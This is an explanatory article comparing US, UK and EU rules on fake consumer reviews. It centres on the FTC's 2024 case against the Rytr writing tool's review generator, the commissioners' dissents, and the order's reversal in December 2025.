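The rule also restricts how sellers remove reviews. A seller may not claim its site shows most or all reviews if it hides some because they are negative. It may withhold reviews it reasonably believes are fake if it applies the same criteria to praise and complaints. A seller that ran a machine-writing detector only on its one-star reviews would fail that condition. Running it on every review would be fairer, but machine wording is a weak reason to believe a review is fake.

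### British and European law

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines a fake review as one that purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience. Its consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Act forbids submitting or commissioning fake reviews, or offering traders services that facilitate them. Unlike the American rule, it requires publishers of reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent fakes and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, can decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it.

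Directive 2019/2161 amended EU consumer law, and member states had to apply the changes from May 2022. It forbids traders to submit false reviews or commission others to do so. A site that shows reviews must tell consumers whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. It may claim that they do only if it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. A site that makes no such claim can leave reviews unchecked if it says so.

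| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites that host reviews** | No duty to check | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must disclose whether and how they check |
| **Maximum penalty** | $51,744 per violation (2024) | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, for coordinated cross-border cases |

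The UK and the EU both ban these practices in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to prove that a fake review changed anyone's purchase. Neither definition of a fake review depends on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### The Rytr case

Rytr, a small company registered in Delaware, sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including emails, blogs and song lyrics. From April 2021, one function wrote reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language and tone, entered a few words such as a product's name, and received up to three drafts. Unlimited use of all 43 functions cost $29 a month.

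The FTC objected that the drafts contained details the user had not supplied. In one session, the user had entered little more than "dog shampoo", and Rytr wrote that the reviewer's dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. In another, the user made a request about a roof inspection, and Rytr wrote as a reviewer who was "a roofer by trade" and had used the company for over two years. The FTC argued that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them.

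According to Rytr's own records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month. Another generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Even if that subscriber always asked for three drafts, they made over 27,000 requests, which is hard to explain by honest reviewing.

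The FTC announced the case on 25 September 2024, before its new rule was in force, and relied on Section 5 alone. It made two charges. The first was that Rytr had given others the **means and instrumentalities** to deceive consumers, an old doctrine that reaches suppliers who never deal with the public. The second was that the service was unfair, which requires three things:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
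2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC argued that fake reviews waste shoppers' money and take sales from honest firms, that shoppers cannot recognize them, and that the feature had little or no legitimate use. The case was one of five that the agency grouped as Operation AI Comply. PYMNTS's *FTC to Settle Complaint Against Rytr for Enabling AI-Generated Reviews* quotes the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, as saying, "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." Consumer Reports (2024) supported the FTC, writing that misleading reviews were by far the most likely use of the feature.

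### Two dissents

Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued against the first charge. He wrote that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to two kinds of supplier. Some sold things that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful use, such as falsely labelled woollens or punch boards for illegal lotteries. Others wrote misleading sales material for other people to repeat, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do. In his view, Rytr did neither, and its tool could draft honest reviews as well as false ones. He argued that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too.

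He accepted that a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive. He said he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use, but he saw no evidence of that. He also objected that regulating AI was premature and that penalizing a supplier because its tool generates text threatened free speech.

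Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, disputed the charge of unfairness. She argued that the injury was speculative because the FTC had not shown that anyone ever posted one of the drafts, and that the FTC had ignored the benefits of saving time and getting more honest customers to write reviews. In her view, even an invented detail could help. A customer who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her dog now sheds more, and say so in her review.

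That can happen, but a customer who never noticed the shedding could as easily leave the sentence in. Holyoak's point about posting is stronger. The usage figures make it very likely that some subscribers were producing fakes, but they do not show how the others used the feature. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. If all of it came from subscriptions, Rytr had the equivalent of at least 10,900 full-year subscribers, even if they all paid the highest price. The 630 who generated more than 100 reviews would then be under 6% of its customers. The dispute over legitimate use depended on what people who generated two or three reviews did with them, and neither side had evidence of that.

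### The order and its reversal

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 16 December 2024 after a 3-2 vote, banned the company for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating customer reviews or advertised for that purpose. The order required no payment. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature before the FTC announced the case. The ban would not have covered a general writing tool that produced a review on request, such as most chatbots.

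In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to AI, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action to implement the plan. Rytr consented to the reversal but had not petitioned for it, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* describes a reversal without a petition as extremely rare.

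The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. The commission found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its service was inherently deceptive, or that it knew its customers were using or publishing the reviews to deceive. It reasoned that, without a violation, the original order protected nobody and only burdened innovation.

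One weak step in this reasoning is the FTC's 2025 claim that the complaint itself acknowledged honest uses, such as an editable first draft. The paragraph the FTC cited says only that the service produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and a later paragraph denies that the service had any significant legitimate use. A better reason for the reversal is that the FTC never alleged that anyone at Rytr knew where the reviews went or had looked at the company's records, which showed a customer generating 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month.

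The reversal does not protect every toolmaker. The FTC says a supplier can still be liable if it knows or has reason to know of a customer's fraud. A service built for fake reviews would also face more legal risk than a general writing assistant. British law may reach further because it forbids offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews, but a court would have to decide whether a drafting function open to everyone counts.

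### Enforcement in 2025

On the day it released Rytr from its order, the FTC also warned ten companies that they might be violating the new rule. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, this was the first public enforcement under the rule, 14 months after it took effect. The FTC did not name the companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies* reports two examples of the conduct that concerned the agency, neither of which requires AI: paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product. The letters told the companies to stop any violations but made no formal finding against them.

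The two announcements fit together. The FTC was pursuing businesses that obtain fake reviews and leaving alone a company whose software could write them.

In the UK, the CMA had been investigating Google and Amazon since 2021 under older consumer law. Both gave formal undertakings in 2025 without a finding that they had broken the law. In January Google agreed to strengthen its detection of fake reviews, put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had boosted their ratings with fakes, and ban people who repeatedly post them. In June Amazon made similar commitments and also agreed to act against sellers who attach a successful product's reviews to a different product, a practice the FTC had left out of its rule. The undertakings deal with accounts and businesses as much as with text, so they apply equally to fakes written by a chatbot.

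### Proving that nobody stayed at the hotel

Because the legal question is whether the experience was real, a regulator does not have to show that a machine wrote the review. It can use messages to a broker, payments, or a guest list without the reviewer's name. A writing tool's records can also provide evidence. Rytr's records included a subscriber who had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name, a pattern that could not have been found by analyzing the reviews' wording.

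The law still depends on detection when investigators decide whose records to request, so the detector's error rate matters. Civil cases in the United States generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. On a site where few reviews are fake, a detector's flag can fall short of that standard because many of the flagged reviews may be genuine (the base-rate problem). Investigators can use a flag to justify requesting records, but they still need the records as evidence. Platforms face the same problem under the British duty to take reasonable steps, and they have to act on thousands of reviews without a court's time or powers.

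The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 may provide some evidence of whether a machine wrote a review's wording, because it requires companies that make text generators to mark the output so that software can recognize it. The rule does not apply when a tool assists with standard editing or leaves the meaning of the user's text substantially unchanged. Polishing an honest review or rewording somebody else's could fall within that exception because both keep the meaning, but turning a complaint into praise would not. Even where a mark is required, a short review has little room for it.
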